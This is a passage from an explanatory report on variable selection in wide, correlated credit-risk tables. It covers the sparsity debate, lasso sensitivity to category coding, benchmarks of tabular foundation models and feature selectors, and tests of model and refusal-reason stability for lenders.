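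where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. A low $q$ means that few variables matter. A low $\gamma$ means that those included have small effects. The model starts with no preference among values of $q$ and learns both numbers from the data. The results for six well-known economic data sets were:

| Outcome | Candidate variables | Rows | How many seem to matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| State murder rates | 284 | 576 | Very few |
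| US industrial production | 130 | 659 | About 23%, but unclear which |
| US stock returns | 144 | 1.4 million | An intermediate share, but unclear which |
| Economic growth by country | 60 | 90 | Probably nearly all |
| Rulings on government takings of property | 138 | 312 | Probably nearly all |
| US stock market premium | 16 | 68 | The data barely say |

Only the murder data look clearly sparse. In the other five datasets, Giannone and colleagues found no variable they could safely leave out. Averaging over many models usually predicted new data better than any single model with few variables, including those from several versions of the lasso, and they see this as one reason ensembles such as boosting and random forests do well. They call the appearance of a short list of variables an "illusion of sparsity", because a method designed to produce a short list will do so whatever the data.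 In their simulations with 200 rows and 100 variables that all mattered, the lasso set most coefficients to zero because each effect was too small to detect, although together the variables predicted a good deal.

Overlap among variables is one reason to expect this. *Benign Overfitting in Economic Forecasting via Noise Regularization* (2023) proves that when many variables reflect a few hidden factors, the best linear formula gives small weights to many variables instead of large weights to a few. A lender's columns on late payments, balances and credit use may well reflect a hidden factor such as financial strain.

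In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity*, Fava and Lopes (2020) replied that the result depends on the bell curve in the formula. It makes a tiny coefficient almost as likely as a zero, so the model tends to keep variables rather than exclude them. They added two columns of random numbers to each of five of the data sets. In the stock market premium data, the model included one of these columns 71% of the time. They then replaced the bell curve with one that allows more large effects. With this change, only 7 of the 130 variables for industrial production appeared more than half the time, and for the property rulings the number fell from 106 to 30. Fava and Lopes still agree that nobody should assume sparsity without evidence.

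Later work mostly supports a view between these two positions. Gruber and Kastner (2022), in *Forecasting macroeconomic data with Bayesian VARs*, found that whether models with few or many predictors forecast better depends on the economic variable and the period. *Testing for sparse idiosyncratic components in factor-augmented regression models* (2023) finds signs that a few individual variables matter in addition to a broad common component.

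Kolesár and colleagues point out that sparsity depends on how the analyst codes the data. Suppose default rates are the same in four regions and higher in a fifth. If one of the four is the baseline category, a single non-zero coefficient describes the pattern. If the fifth is the baseline, the pattern takes four. Ordinary regression gives the same predictions either way, but the lasso does not. They found that the main estimate in one study of Black workers' jobs after the Second World War ranged from 0.24 to 0.66 depending only on which redundant columns they dropped. Their paper concerns estimates of cause and effect, where a biased coefficient does more harm than in prediction. Still, a lender that gives every home state its own column should check whether the lasso selects the same variables when the baseline changes. Weight-of-evidence coding avoids the problem because it keeps each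 variable in one column.

None of the six data sets is about credit, and four have fewer than 600 rows. The stock returns are closest to a loan book in shape, but even with 1.4 million rows, it remained unclear which variables belong in the model. Every method had practically the same squared error there, partly because monthly returns are so hard to predict. A short list of variables may predict nearly as well as the full table, as 10 of 87 columns did in the Lending Club study, but that does not show that those 10 are the variables that matter. The debate is therefore a bigger problem for a firm that presents its list as a discovery about borrowers than for one that uses it as a convenient set of inputs.

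### Tests on real tables

The most relevant business evidence comes from *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026), which compared 33 methods on 14 data sets of loan defaults and 27 methods on 7 data sets of the share of a loan lost after default. Two recent tabular foundation models, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, had the best average results without any tuning. Their lead was largest with few rows or few defaults, when chance misleads selection most. The study therefore strengthens the case for using an opaque model with a post-hoc explanation in small portfolios. Separate experiments varied the number of rows and the share of defaults but not the number of correlated variables, so the study doesn't show how that number affects the results.

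Foundation models can now at least accept wide business tables. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) reports the best results of any untuned model on TabArena, including data sets with up to 2,000 columns. *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports that its successor handles a million rows with 200 columns or 100,000 rows with 2,000, so a table like the Federal Reserve's would probably fit. Both reports come from the models' developers. *TabPFN-Wide* (2025) handles up to 60,000 columns, but on biomedical data, which are very different from loan data.

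In *A Performance-Driven Benchmark for Feature Selection in Tabular Deep Learning*, Cherepanova, Levin and colleagues (2023) studied the effect of unwanted columns. They added extra columns to 12 data sets until the extras made up 50% or 75% of the total. The extras were pure noise, copies of real columns with noise added, or products of two real columns. Each feature selection method then kept as many columns as the original data set had, and a neural network made predictions from those columns. The table gives average ranks for a simple network, where lower is better. Deep Lasso, their own method, extends the lasso's idea to neural networks.

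| Extra columns | No selection | Lasso | XGBoost's ranking | Deep Lasso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, 50% | 8.1 | 5.9 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Noise, 75% | 7.4 | 4.3 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| Noisy copies, 50% | 8.0 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Noisy copies, 75% | 7.6 | 5.0 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Products, 50% | 4.5 | 5.3 | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| Products, 75% | 4.9 | 3.7 | 5.0 | 2.2 |

XGBoost's ranking was a better selector than the lasso in every setting except the one where three-quarters of the columns were products. On eye-movement data with 50% noise, the network was right 53.8% of the time without selection, 54.7% after the lasso and 59.0% after XGBoost. The lasso also did consistently worse with noisy copies, which are the closest match to a lender's overlapping columns. Like the Friedman-function simulation, these results favour letting the ensemble pick its own variables over running the lasso first. But because the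 lasso did better when most columns were products, a firm that generates many ratios and interactions should try both.

The same study confirmed the finding of Grinsztajn and colleagues that added noise hurts boosted trees less than a simple neural network. Selecting variables for an ensemble therefore matters more for explanation than for accuracy. Capital One, an American bank, helped fund the research, but none of the 12 data sets concerns lending or insurance.

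### A lasso followed by a neural network

For a hybrid on a really wide table, the available evidence is medical. Mithra (2025), in *Hybrid Penalized Regression–MLP Models for Outcome Prediction in HDLSS Health Data*, predicted diabetes for 4,863 participants in an American health survey, using 1,657 columns. The first hybrid passed every variable with a non-zero lasso coefficient to a small neural network. The second passed on exactly 100 variables to a deeper network. The scores are averages over three rounds of cross-validation:

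| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Lasso logistic regression | 0.987 |
| Ridge logistic regression | 0.979 |
| Neural network on all columns | 0.953–0.956 |
| First hybrid | 0.967 |
| Second hybrid | 0.986 |

Variable selection helped the neural network, but neither hybrid had a higher AUC than the lasso alone. On this evidence, a firm would do better to use only the lasso, which is also easier to interpret.

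The evidence is weak, though. The predictors included blood glucose and HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, and the paper uses both to define who has diabetes. The most important variables in the final model included diagnoses and medicines. Predictors that nearly reveal the outcome leave little for a second stage to add, and a lender predicting future defaults has no such predictors.

Mithra also reports that the lasso kept 430, 477 and 446 variables in the three rounds, and treats this as a sign of instability. These counts are fairly similar, but stability depends on whether the lists contain the same variables, which the counts cannot show. Two random lists of 430 and 477 columns out of 1,657 would share about 124. Fixing the number at 100 makes the count constant, but the variables could still change from round to round.

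### Explainable boosting machines on wide tables

There seems to be no published test of EBMs on a business table with hundreds of overlapping columns. Their training method suggests that they tend to share an effect among near-identical columns, whereas the lasso picks one. Sharing should make an EBM's curves steadier from one retraining to the next, but each curve looks less important than it is. A refusal notice could then give a misleading main reason, as in the earlier example of six overlapping late-payment variables, unless the lender grouped the columns first.

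### What a firm should measure

A random test split can hide the damage that overlap does, because near-copies move together in the test rows just as they do in the training rows. In the earlier example, three pairs of coefficients for income and credit limit gave practically the same predictions. Suppose the bank later raises every customer's credit limit by one standard deviation while incomes stay the same:

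| Coefficient on income | Coefficient on credit limit | Change in predicted odds of default |
|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 0 | None |
| −0.3 | −0.3 | 26% lower |
| −1.0 | +0.4 | 49% higher |

A firm could distinguish these models only by testing them on loans made after the change. It should therefore compare its candidate models on later data, over more than one period if possible, whichever compromise it prefers.

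The firm should also retrain each candidate, for example 20 times on random halves of the data, and compare the chosen variables. If two runs each pick 8 variables and share 5, their Jaccard index is 5/11, or 0.45. But if the other three variables in one run are near-copies of the other three in the second, the two models use the same information, and the index calculated on groups of variables is 1. *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (2025) offers a measure that does not need groups. It checks how closely a variable aligns with the whole set chosen in each run, so a near-copy gets most of the credit an exact match would. If the score is low for variables but high for groups, the firm can trust which groups the model selects but not which variables it picks within them.

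The stated reasons should be tested separately, because two models with the same variables can still weight them differently. The firm can score a fixed set of refused applications with all 20 models and count how often the main reason stays the same, before and after grouping. A changed reason does not make a notice unlawful. But if retraining on equally good data changes the main reason for a third of applicants, the firm should not tell them that fixing that one thing will get them a loan. Scorecards and EBMs should go through the same test, because even a validator who reads every number in a scorecard can't see that a near-copy almost replaced one of its variables.
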